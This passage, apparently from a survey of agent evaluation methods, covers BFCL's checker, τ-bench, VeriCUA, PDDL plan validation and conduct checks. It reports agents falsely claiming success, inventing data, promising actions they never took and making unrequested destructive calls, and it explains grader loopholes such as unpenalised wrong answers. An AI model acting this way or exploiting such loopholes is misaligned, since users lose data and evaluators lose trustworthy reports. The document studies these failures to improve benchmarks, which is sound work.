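Kovalenko and Redchych read the code of the March 2026 version to find out what its multi-turn checker does. It uses 200 conversations, each in four variants, and eight simulated services, such as a file system and a travel agency. The person who wrote each conversation also recorded the calls that solve each turn.

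After a turn, the checker runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on a twin copy. The turn passes if it meets two conditions:

1. Every service has the same public attributes as its twin.
2. Every result that the reference calls returned also appears among the results of the model's calls so far, in any order.

The code also contains a check on the order of calls, but the developers have disabled it. A turn fails automatically if the reference contains calls and the checker finds none in the model's output.

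In a hypothetical turn, a user asks the model to delete draft.txt and count the lines in notes.txt. The reference solution calls a delete function and a line-counting function.

| What the model does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Makes the two calls in the opposite order | Pass |
| Makes both calls, and reads notes.txt four times | Pass |
| Makes both calls, then tells the user the wrong number of lines | Pass |
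| Deletes draft.txt, reads notes.txt and counts the lines correctly itself | Fail |
| Asks "Shall I delete draft.txt?" and waits | Fail |

The extra reads carry no penalty because they leave the public state unchanged. For the same reason, a model could delete notes.txt and recreate it with identical contents without penalty. The wrong number passes because neither condition covers the message to the user.

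A model that counts the lines by another method fails because the line-counting function's result never appears. The last model fails because the user's turns are scripted in advance, so nobody answers its question and the turn ends without a call. Some turns reward a model for asking about missing information, but none rewards it for asking permission. The section on conduct discusses an alternative score, built by Kovalenko and Redchych, that takes such behaviour into account.

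The checker also misses *hidden state*, meaning attributes that the code marks as private, such as the file system's current folder. A model can move to the wrong folder without penalty unless a later call reveals the mistake.

BFCL can also penalise an agent for the format of its output. The checker uses a separate decoder for each model to find the calls in the model's output, and silently drops any step the decoder cannot read. In Kovalenko and Redchych's test, Phi-4-mini scored zero because its decoder recognised none of its output as calls. Someone using BFCL to compare architectures would need to ensure that the decoder can also find calls inside a program, or else record the calls at the service.

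### Where the reference path remains

State-based graders often still derive the expected end state from a reference path. τ-bench, like UniACE in the previous section, obtains it by replaying the author's recorded solution. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which aims to improve the coverage and difficulty of agent benchmarks, describes the target state as "induced by a gold tool-call sequence".

One retail customer in τ-bench wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The recorded solution contains a single action, returning the bottle, and no lookups. The agent's messages must also contain "54.04" and "41.64".

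Using a reference path this way restricts agents much less than matching their steps against it. But an error in the recorded solution becomes an error in the expected state, and the grader will reject any other good outcome that the author overlooked.

BFCL depends more on the path the agent takes, because the model's calls must reproduce the results of the reference calls. This ensures that the model has obtained the information it needs, but favours agents that use the same functions as the reference calls. To compare architectures, an evaluator could check the final answer instead. If the answer must come from a tool rather than from memory, the task can use invented data.

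Agent-Diff uses another method to grade an agent's result without grading the steps it took. To create a task, Agent-Diff selects a set of API functions at random and has a language model write a task that would need them. The model also writes the assertions, but these describe changes to the data, so an agent can pass by calling other functions.

### An LLM judge that sees only the answer

Some tasks leave no changes to inspect. An agent that looks up information in several places produces only an answer, and answers may vary too much for a program to check. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues) contains 600 such requests, which agents answer using 188 tools on 33 servers. It uses only servers that keep no lasting state, because resetting and tracking changes would have made the tests harder to repeat.

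The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the request, a reference answer and the agent's answer, but not the trace. It is instructed to pass an answer that meets the user's main need and contains the specific outside data the request calls for, and to disregard length and formatting. Long reasoning in the trace therefore can't affect the verdict, though it could in the cases described earlier.

To test the judge, three experts graded 60 answers. The judge agreed with their majority verdict on 55 of them (91.67%, Cohen's kappa 0.734). With so few answers, the true agreement rate could be from about 82% to 96%. All 60 came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the test doesn't show whether the judge is equally accurate for agents that write differently.

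The judge made it possible to compare two ways of running the same model. Qwen3-235B succeeded on 64.7% of requests in a ReAct loop and 40.2% with its built-in format for tool calls. In the built-in format, it often failed to make a needed call, which ended the run early. Claude 4 Sonnet did better with the built-in format, at 58.0% against 49.2%. Judging errors alone are unlikely to explain Qwen3's 24.5-point gap, but they could explain a gap of two or three points.

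Reference answers also go out of date. Guo and colleagues recorded the answers to time-sensitive requests when they built the benchmark, so if the correct answer has since changed, the judge may reject an agent that reports the current one. Running agents on saved data would avoid this, as would a getter like OSWorld's that fetches the current value.

### VeriCUA inspects the environment

If a task changes a computer but nobody has written a grading script for it, a judge that sees only the final screen can miss the change that matters. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, let the judge investigate. After the agent stops, a language model inspects the computer in four stages:

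1. It looks at the installed programs, folders and databases to learn where the task might have left evidence.
2. It writes a list of requirements for the end state, without prescribing how the agent should have reached it.
3. It checks them by taking screenshots, reading files and querying databases, using each finding to decide what to inspect next.
4. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown.

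VeriCUA separates *attested* evidence, such as a file it has read, from *asserted* evidence, such as the agent's statement that it has finished. An agent's statement can suggest where to look but cannot by itself show that the agent met a requirement. VeriCUA marks a requirement as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it. It abstains if no essential requirement is marked unmet but the status of at least one is unknown.

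Sun and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the official graders of three benchmarks: AndroidWorld for phones, OSWorld for desktops, and ScienceBoard for scientific software. The simple judge in the table received only the instruction and the final screenshot. In the overall accuracy, an abstention counts as a verdict of failure.

| Benchmark | Simple judge's accuracy | VeriCUA's accuracy | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on those runs |
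|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% | 90.5% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 73.4% | 79.5% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 71.6% | 86.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

Much of the benefit comes from checking data that the screen doesn't show. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA could decide whether a run had succeeded in only 45% of cases from the graphical interface alone. Checking files and databases as well raised this to 82% without adding false positives.

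VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of false reports of success. In one case, the user wanted a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. The simple judge and a grading script that a model had written for the task both accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

The ScienceBoard accuracy is high partly because the agent failed most of the tasks. It succeeded on only 23.7% of them, so a judge that rejected every run would have been right 76.3% of the time, more often than the simple judge. VeriCUA accepted 60% of the successful runs and 5.4% of the failed ones. If those rates held for every agent, a real 10-point gap in success rate between two agents would appear as about 5.5 points. If the rates differed between agents, the ranking could change. The study doesn't test whether they do, because one kind of agent produced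 all the runs on each benchmark.

VeriCUA can also work from a recording when the computer is no longer available, but this brings back some of the problems with traces. If the recording is inconclusive, VeriCUA uses an initial judgment based on the last few screens and the agent's thoughts and actions, as it did for 23% of recorded WebArena runs. To compare architectures, the evaluator should instead save a snapshot of each computer at the end of the run for VeriCUA to inspect.

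In one set of AndroidWorld runs, a VeriCUA check took an average of 97 seconds and 39,200 tokens, compared with 60 seconds and 16,200 tokens when a model wrote and ran a single script. For a benchmark that evaluators will use many times, writing a proper test for each task is probably better. VeriCUA is more useful for new tasks that have no test yet, with a person reviewing the runs on which it abstains.

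## Checking plans with a formal validator

The state checks in the previous section mainly test where a run ended. Researchers in classical planning, a field of AI much older than language models, also check that each step was possible when the agent took it, without needing a reference path. They write down exactly what each action requires and what it changes. A program can then check any proposed plan against those rules, step by step, whatever kind of agent produced it.

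### What makes a plan valid

A classical planning task has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a start state s₀ and a set of goal states G. A *state* is a complete list of the facts that hold at one moment. Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. An action a is *applicable* in state s if its preconditions hold in s, and applying it produces the state γ(s, a).

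A plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ therefore produces a chain of states,

sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ).

The plan is *executable* if every action is applicable at its turn. It is *valid* if it is executable and the last state, sₙ, is in G. Validity doesn't depend on how anyone found the plan or what other plans exist.

The standard teaching example is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table and can hold one at a time. It has four actions:

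| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x is on the table, nothing is on x, the arm is empty | The arm holds x |
| put-down x | The arm holds x | x is on the table, the arm is empty |
| unstack x from y | x is on y, nothing is on x, the arm is empty | The arm holds x, nothing is on y |
| stack x on y | The arm holds x, nothing is on y | x is on y, the arm is empty |

Suppose block C sits on block A, while A, B and D stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B. Here are three plans:

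| Step | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | unstack C from A | unstack C from A |
| 2 | put-down C | stack C on D | pick-up A |
| 3 | pick-up A | pick-up A | stack A on B |
| 4 | stack A on B | stack A on B | put-down C |
| Verdict | Valid | Valid | Fails at step 2, because the arm still holds C |

Plans 1 and 2 leave C in different places, but the goal doesn't constrain C, so both are valid. Plan 3 contains the same four actions as Plan 1, but in an impossible order. If Plan 1 were the reference path, the any-order match described earlier would give Plan 3 full marks and fail Plan 2.

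### PDDL and VAL

Researchers usually write such rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A *domain file* defines the kinds of facts and the actions, and a *task file* lists the objects, the start state and the goal. In PDDL, picking up a block looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (arm-empty) (clear ?x) (on-table ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (arm-empty))
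               (not (clear ?x)) (not (on-table ?x))))
```

VAL is the standard program for checking a plan against these files. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes how VAL checks each action's preconditions in order, then compares the final state with the goal. If a precondition fails, VAL can report it and the step where it failed. An evaluator can then distinguish a plan that broke a rule from one that obeyed every rule but did not reach the goal.

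Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. *PDDL2.1* (2011) explains that for PDDL tasks without numbers or durations, a validator only has to simulate a finite list of actions. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) argues that a validator deserves more trust than the system that produced the plan, because the validator can be a simple program that people can inspect. A validator can still be wrong, because some parts of PDDL have more than one interpretation and computers can test some numerical conditions only to within a tolerance.

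*ProtoReasoning* (2025), which trains models partly on PDDL tasks, accepts any plan that passes the validator VAL, because a task can have many valid plans. It compares a plan with a solver's result only when the task asks for the lowest-cost plan, and then it compares their costs rather than their steps.

### PlanBench and the early results

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to language models. It described Blocksworld and a parcel-delivery domain in English, translated each model's answer back into formal actions, and ran a validator on the result. In one example, GPT-4 used six steps where the stored plan had four, because it moved a block unnecessarily. The validator accepted the longer plan. Across 600 small Blocksworld tasks, GPT-4 produced a valid plan 34.3% of the time.

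PlanBench also has disguised versions of its tasks, in which misleading words or random strings replace the ordinary names. The change makes no difference to a conventional planning program, but language models did far worse on the disguised tasks. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On 110 larger tasks that needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%.

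### Fifty tasks with hidden rules

These tests compared models. In October 2026, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* used the same kind of check to compare ways of organising a model's work. Researchers have credited methods such as ReAct with planning, monitoring progress and correcting mistakes. The study examined whether validated actions support those claims.

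The benchmark has ten tasks in each of five domains. Three domains are classics: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and Logistics (trucks and aircraft deliver parcels). The other two are new. LoadBalancing assigns internet traffic to servers, and Hospital assigns patients to beds. In each domain, eight tasks have a solution and two have none. The shortest solution to each solvable task takes between 2 and 63 actions.

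The model receives an English description that GPT-5 wrote from the PDDL files and the researchers checked by hand. VAL checks every action against the PDDL files, which the model is not given.

For a valid plan, the score is

score = L\* / L,

where L\* is the length of the shortest valid plan and L is the length of the agent's plan. GPT-4's six-step plan in the PlanBench example would score 4/6, or 0.67. Recognising that a task has no solution scores 1, and any failure scores 0. The study also reports plain success rates, which are easier to compare with other benchmarks.

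In the *offline* half of the study, the model reads the description and returns a complete plan or the word "unsolvable". Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tried six prompting strategies:

- *Direct*: the model writes the plan in one call.
- *Chain of thought*: it reasons step by step, then writes the plan.
- *Plan-and-Solve*: it lists subgoals, then turns them into actions.
- *Step-Back*: it lists the constraints that apply, then writes the plan.
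- *Self-Refine*: it drafts a plan, looks for errors in names and format, and revises.
- *Tree of Thoughts*: it proposes several ways to continue, rates them, and keeps the best two at each stage.

In the *online* half, an agent has tools for reading the rules and inspecting the current state, and one tool for carrying out an action. An action whose preconditions don't hold ends the run at once, but a misspelled name only returns an error. The three architectures are a ReAct loop; Reflexion, which adds notes about earlier errors; and Critic, in which a second call to the same model reviews each action before it happens.

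The researchers ran GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash once on every task with every method, for a total of 1,200 offline runs and 600 online runs.

### Why acting online need not be harder

An online agent can do everything an offline planner can. Take any offline planner and build an agent that works like this:

1. It makes four calls to read the task, the objects, the rules and the current state.
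2. It gives that information to the offline planner and receives a plan.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time.
4. It submits the result.

The tasks contain no chance events, so a valid plan can fail in execution only if the agent runs out of calls. A plan of length L needs L + 5 calls, and the budget is 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is larger. A ten-step optimal plan therefore needs 15 of its 30 calls, and every successful offline plan in the study would have fitted its budget.

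If an agent does worse online than the same model does offline, the environment has not made success impossible, but the harness may still make the job harder. The model receives one complete description offline, whereas online it has to ask for the information and reads it in several pieces, with different wording.

### Models, strategies and architectures

Every model did worse online. The table gives success rates on the 40 solvable tasks for some of the methods:

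| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Plan-and-Solve | Tree of Thoughts | ReAct | Reflexion | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
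| Average | 35.0% | 47.5% | 45.0% | 27.5% | 23.1% | 20.6% | 19.4% |

The best success rates were 77.5% offline and 40.0% online, both with GPT-4o. Chain of thought raised success by 15 to 20 points for three models and slightly lowered it for the fourth. With only 40 tasks, none of the differences between methods passed the study's significance test (explained in a later section), though some of the gains may be real. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as direct prompting and did worse with three of the four models.

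Online success ranged from 5% for the weakest model to 37% for the strongest, averaged over the three architectures. The architectures differed much less, with averages over the models ranging from 19% to 23%. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that planning performance seems to depend mainly on the underlying model.

That conclusion is sound for these three architectures, but all of them are built around the same ReAct loop. The study tests no online agent that plans first, writes code or divides the work among a team, though it does describe an agent that plans first in the proof above. If that agent used GPT-4o with chain of thought, and could turn the tools' answers into the description that the offline planner received, it would solve the same 31 of 40 tasks online, whereas ReAct solved 16. That gap of 37.5 points is larger than the 32-point range between models, so architecture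 may still matter a great deal. However, the environment suits planning ahead, since nothing unexpected happens in it.

### What the validator found in the failures

Offline, 89% of the failures on solvable tasks contained an inapplicable action, meaning one that the rules did not allow at that point. Online, such an action ended 84% of the failed runs.

Some models wrote many plans that were executable but did not reach the goal. With direct prompting, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote executable plans for 45.0% of the solvable tasks but reached the goal in only 25.0% of the tasks. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's figures were 80.0% and 77.5%, so nearly all its executable plans succeeded. Of the plans that reached the goal, 83% were as short as possible.

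The online agents' instructions advised them to inspect the state when unsure, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the runs in which an agent acted, it never inspected the state. More inspection might have prevented many of the illegal actions, but a lack of inspection can't fully explain why the online agents did worse than the offline planners, which could not inspect anything. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the online agents committed to single actions before working out a full plan.

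The critic didn't help, probably because it saw the same history as the agent and had no tools. On solvable tasks, illegal actions ended 66% of runs with the critic, compared with 67% for plain ReAct. Another 15.0% ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for ReAct, because each rejected proposal used up a call. The researchers suggest letting a validator block illegal actions. Adding one to a benchmark would change what the benchmark measures, since an agent could then rely on the validator to find its mistakes.

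### Tasks with no solution

A formal model also lets an evaluator prove that a task is impossible, for instance by searching every state the agent could reach. The study's unsolvable tasks are slightly altered versions of solvable ones. In one Logistics task, the destination city has no truck, and in a Blocksworld task, the goal is a tower whose blocks would have to sit on one another in a circle.

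The systems recognised that the task was impossible in 32 of the 360 runs on unsolvable tasks, or 8.9%. Of the 22 offline successes, 13 came from one easy Gripper task in which the robot could never pick anything up. The best combinations of model and method recognised four of the ten unsolvable tasks. In the 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, only one system wrongly declared the task impossible.

As with the impossible tasks in WebArena, an evaluator needs to know both how often an agent identifies unsolvable tasks and how often it wrongly rejects solvable ones. In the 2024 study, o1-preview identified 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks and never rejected a solvable one. When random strings replaced the names, it identified 16% and wrongly rejected 11.5% of the solvable tasks.

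Evaluators can also build impossible tasks without a formal model. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran three models on existing tool-use benchmarks, then removed the tools that appeared in every successful run of a task. A task might still be solvable without those tools, a weakness this method shares with reference paths, so two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools.

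Newer models did better on these tasks, but on a different test, in which the model must judge whether a task is feasible before starting. A missing tool may also be easier to notice than a contradiction in the goal. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, the lowest rate among nine models working alone.

Qwen3.5-122B wrongly carried on with 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone. When it acted as a planner for a second model, the rate fell to 4.1% with GPT-5.5 carrying out the plan and 2.6% with GPT-OSS-120B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because a planner has to list the abilities a task needs, which exposes a missing tool early. The result is some evidence that architecture matters, but the measure counts only impossible tasks, so a planner that gave up too readily would also score well.

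### How far the October results reach

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models that don't reason at length before answering, because the prompting strategies were designed for such models. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. They ran each combination only once per task, so the study doesn't measure how much results vary between attempts. They also adapted some methods. For example, Reflexion normally learns from one attempt to the next, but here it had to learn within a single attempt.

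Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also chose to end a run at the first illegal action, which affects the comparison between the two halves of the study. The rule removes an online agent's main advantage, which is that it can see an error and try something else. They defend it as a safety requirement, since an illegal action in a deployed system might be dangerous or physically impossible. That is reasonable for a hospital, but an airline's booking system would normally reject an invalid change, and an agent that then corrected itself would have done no harm. An evaluator could report results with and without the rule.

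### What reasoning models can do

Reasoning models have changed the picture of what language models can plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. They gave the models the PDDL itself, allowed no tools, and checked every plan with VAL:

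| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a widely used planning program | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best conventional planner, though not in every domain. On Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles, it solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34. Each planner was also limited to one processor core and 30 minutes, while the models ran on large computer clusters.

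*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) also examines plan length. In Blocksworld tasks with a growing number of blocks to collect, Gemini 3 Pro found some optimal (shortest possible) plans with more than 100 target blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25. The paper describes the model's successful plans as consistently optimal, but also reports that about 58% of the plans in this test were valid and only 21% were optimal. If those figures are right, many valid plans were longer than necessary, which a success rate alone would not show.

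The wording of a task still matters. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld tasks while leaving every valid plan unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40.0% when every name was replaced. The model never declined to answer, and the extra failures came from malformed or illegal actions. This is another reason to give every agent the same description.

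All three studies test models that write a whole plan in one go. The results for GPT-5 and the Gemini models make it likely that the October success rates would be much higher with current models, but they don't show whether the architectures would still score so close together.

### Why most tasks have no such model

A validator's verdicts are only as accurate as the rules it is given, and for most jobs nobody has written those rules. For the airline task in the earlier sections, the PDDL action for changing a reservation might require that the new flight has a free seat and covers the same route, that the ticket allows changes, and that the customer has agreed. If the action omits the customer's agreement, the validator will pass an agent that changes bookings without asking. If the action includes a condition that the airline doesn't impose, the validator will reject good runs.

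People make mistakes in specifications even in fields they know well. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013), which studied planning for emergency response teams, warns that a specification may give the wrong number of responders or omit constraints that people take for granted. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that most of the PDDL language models wrote on one benchmark had valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

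Classical planning also assumes that the planner knows the start state and that nothing changes unless it acts. An airline agent doesn't know the fares until it looks them up, and another customer may take the last seat in the meantime. "Change R17 to whichever flight is cheapest" is a sensible plan, but a classical validator can't check it because it doesn't name a flight. The evaluator can instead validate the actions the agent took, as recorded at the airline's server. Each recorded action names a flight, and the evaluator knows what the database contained at the time. The same check works for a ReAct loop, a program or a team, as long as the log gives the order of their actions.

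Some goals, such as writing a useful research report, cannot be described formally in a language like PDDL. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) treats judging a plan written in ordinary language, without a correct plan for comparison, as an open problem, and finds that language models are brittle judges of such plans.

A full model is most worthwhile when there are few actions, the rules are stable and mistakes have serious consequences, as in assigning hospital beds or moving traffic between servers. In other cases, an evaluator can formalise only the most important rules, such as getting the customer's consent before changing a booking, and check the log for violations.

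## Checking conduct and progress without prescribing a route

Grading only the result ignores how an agent behaved while reaching it. Suppose the airline agent from the earlier sections moves R17 to flight 214 and tells the customer about the $38 difference. It would pass even if it had changed the booking before the customer agreed. It would also pass if it had cancelled R18 by mistake and restored it a minute later, though another customer could have taken the seat in the meantime. The same is true if it had falsely told the customer that the airline never gives refunds, or if it had chosen flight 214 without looking at any other flight and been lucky.

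Comparing the start and end states would not show any of this. But scoring the agent's steps or its reasoning text would bring back the problems described earlier. The evaluator therefore needs rules for conduct that apply equally to a ReAct loop, a program and a team.

### Corrupt successes on τ-bench

A *corrupt success* is a run that reaches the required final state while breaking a rule or misinforming the user. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how common such runs are on τ-bench. They describe each run along four axes:

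- *Utility* is whether the agent completed the task, according to the benchmark's own test.
- *Efficiency* covers time, tokens, turns and tool calls.
- *Interaction quality* covers how much the user had to write, and whether the agent respected the user's wishes and answered their questions.
- *Procedural integrity* is whether the agent's actions and statements agreed with the policy and the data.

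Their stricter score multiplies success by six checks from the last two axes:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf.

Every factor is 0 or 1, so one failed check turns a success into a failure. On the airline task, these actions would fail them:

| Check | An action that fails it |
|---|---|
| Policy compliance (I_pc) | Changing a booking without the confirmation that the policy requires |
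| Policy faithfulness (I_pf) | Telling the customer about a fee that the policy doesn't contain |
| Execution consistency (I_ec) | Saying "I've changed your booking" without having made the call |
| Data faithfulness (I_df) | Quoting a fare that no tool returned |
| Intent adherence (I_intent) | Ignoring the customer's request for a direct flight |
| Question fulfilment (I_qf) | Leaving a direct question unanswered without saying why |

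Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each task. GPT-5 then judged every run, with access to the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: success rate | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Retail: success rate with the six checks | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Airline: success rate | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Airline: success rate with the six checks | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
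| Retail: all four runs succeed | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Retail: all four succeed with the six checks | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. On the retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi before the checks (0.68 versus 0.61) but lower after them (0.16 versus 0.27).

Many of the violations were false statements rather than forbidden actions. Among the corrupt airline successes, 26% to 48% of the errors were misstatements of policy. Mistral also invented flight details and miscalculated refunds. GPT-5 repeatedly promised to do something once the user confirmed it but then never did it.

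The airline figures are fairly secure, because Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% of the flags. They did not do this for the retail tasks, where the ranking reversed. A separate check of 150 of the judge's findings confirmed 89%. If 11% of the flagged retail successes were actually clean, Mistral would rise to about 0.22 and Kimi to about 0.31, so Kimi would still lead. The reversal would disappear only if the judge had wrongly flagged a much larger share of Mistral's successes than of Kimi's. Reading the flagged runs also can't reveal violations that the judge, GPT-5, missed, and it may have missed more of its own than of other models'.

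The gate penalises every violation equally, so an agent that misdescribes a baggage rule loses as much as one that issues a forbidden refund. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk. In *ClawTrack*, a benchmark discussed below, only severe safety violations can reduce the task score to zero, which seems a better default for ranking. The two policy checks also need written rules. Without them, only the other four checks remain, and the judge can't apply unwritten customs that staff know.

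Although the study compared models, the six checks could also compare architectures. They concern what the agent did, what it told the user and what the tools returned, so an agent doesn't have to write down its reasoning to pass.

### Checking every change for harm

An evaluator can find some kinds of misconduct without a judge. Kovalenko and Redchych built CAREFUL-BENCH to add such checks to BFCL, which compares the states that the agent and a reference solution leave behind. They first worked out what each of BFCL's 128 functions does:

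1. They ran every function from a range of starting states and compared the state before and after. A function that changed nothing was a *read*, and one that changed something was a *write*. There were 79 reads and 49 writes.
2. They repeated each write to see whether the second call changed anything more. Copying a file twice does, for example, but deleting it twice doesn't.
3. Two people and two language models marked the writes that were *destructive*, meaning that the effect reaches other people or is impossible to undo. A write counted as destructive if any of the four marked it, which gave 24 destructive functions.

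The scorer then replays a logged conversation call by call and saves the state after each call. A conversation passes if it passes BFCL's own check, contains no destructive calls beyond those in the reference solution, and doesn't repeat a write when the repeat has a further effect. A model that deletes a file and recreates it no longer passes, because the scorer detects the deletion.

The new score hardly changed the order of 11 open models. Its rank correlation with the old score was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. But the leader, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, fell 14.5 points, from 77.0% to 62.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model tested separately, fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and overtook it. When the conversation lacked a function that the model needed, Llama-xLAM-2-8B lost 22 points. It made 104 unrequested destructive calls, often as substitutes for the missing function.

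So a careless agent can lead a ranking even when the ranking as a whole looks sound. The correlation comes from models in one standard harness, so it doesn't show that a comparison of architectures would be equally stable.

The score still depends partly on a reference path, because the reference solution determines which destructive calls count as requested. If the reference moves a file with one function and the agent copies the file and deletes the original, the scorer counts the deletion as unrequested. To compare architectures, an evaluator could instead list the permitted effects, such as "this file may leave this folder".

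The method also misses harm that the simulation doesn't model. For instance, BFCL's trading service doesn't deduct money when a model places an order, so Kovalenko and Redchych needed people to mark some functions as destructive. Replay can't detect false statements to the user either. The evaluator would need a separate check for those.

### Why a clarifying question earns nothing

Sometimes an agent should stop and ask. Two of BFCL's four multi-turn categories include such a case, a turn on which the user leaves out a necessary detail or the benchmark withholds a necessary function. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the checker skips these turns, although Kovalenko and Redchych describe them as rewarding a model for asking. The reference solution contains no calls for such a turn, so the checker has nothing to compare.

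Suppose a user asks two models to buy shares without naming the company. One asks which company, and the other guesses and places an order. Neither response earns or loses credit on that turn. The guess counts against the second model only if it leaves the account in the wrong state later. If the first model asks again on the next turn, before placing the order, the scripted user doesn't reply and the model fails the conversation.

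Liu and Han noticed that the benchmark already contains a fairer test. Each incomplete request has a twin in another category that includes the missing piece. A good model should act on the complete request and hold back on the incomplete one, so they scored

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete requests on which the model acts + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back).

"Acts" means that the model attempts a call that would change something, such as an order or a file write. Looking something up doesn't count. A model that always acts scores 50%, and so does a model that never acts. Here are three of the seven models they tested on 223 pairs:

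| Model | BFCL score on the incomplete items | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 ranked first on the decision but sixth on BFCL's score, while Qwen3.6-27B ranked first on BFCL's score and fifth on the decision. The top six models were within five points of one another on the decision, so their exact order is uncertain, but it is much clearer that BFCL's score is a poor guide to whether a model asks when it should.

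Liu and Han confirmed this with a one-line change to the prompt. When they told GPT-5.4 to act without asking, its BFCL scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, but its decision accuracy hardly changed. When they told Gemma-4-31B-it to ask before guessing, its decision accuracy rose by 4.5 points and its BFCL score fell in three of the four categories. A developer tuning an agent to BFCL would therefore have a reason to discourage questions.

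Pairing the requests matters because a test of restraint alone rewards giving up, as WebArena's impossible tasks do. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that use phone-like tools, includes tasks that the available tools cannot complete. Mistral-7B scored 76.8 on these and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although GPT-4o did far better overall. Mistral-7B avoided forbidden calls largely because it often failed to make any calls.

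The other remedy is to provide a user who answers. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote a program that acts as this user and can approve a proposed action, refuse it or repeat the request. With it, Claude Haiku 5.5's average BFCL score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. Models that rarely asked didn't improve significantly, and neither did two models that asked often but didn't reliably act on the answers.

The models mostly asked for information, not permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive action, Haiku completed only six with the user's approval for every such action, and no other model completed more than one. BFCL didn't include an instruction to seek approval, so these results don't show that the models would ignore an explicit rule. An evaluator who wants agents to ask for permission should include that rule in the task.

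### The case for grading the process

*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should go further and grade the whole process, and considers this essential in fields such as medicine, law and finance. An agent that reaches the right answer by an unsound method may fail on the next case, and a doctor or lawyer who sees only a plausible answer has no warning. It can also be hard to tell which component caused a failure when several work together.

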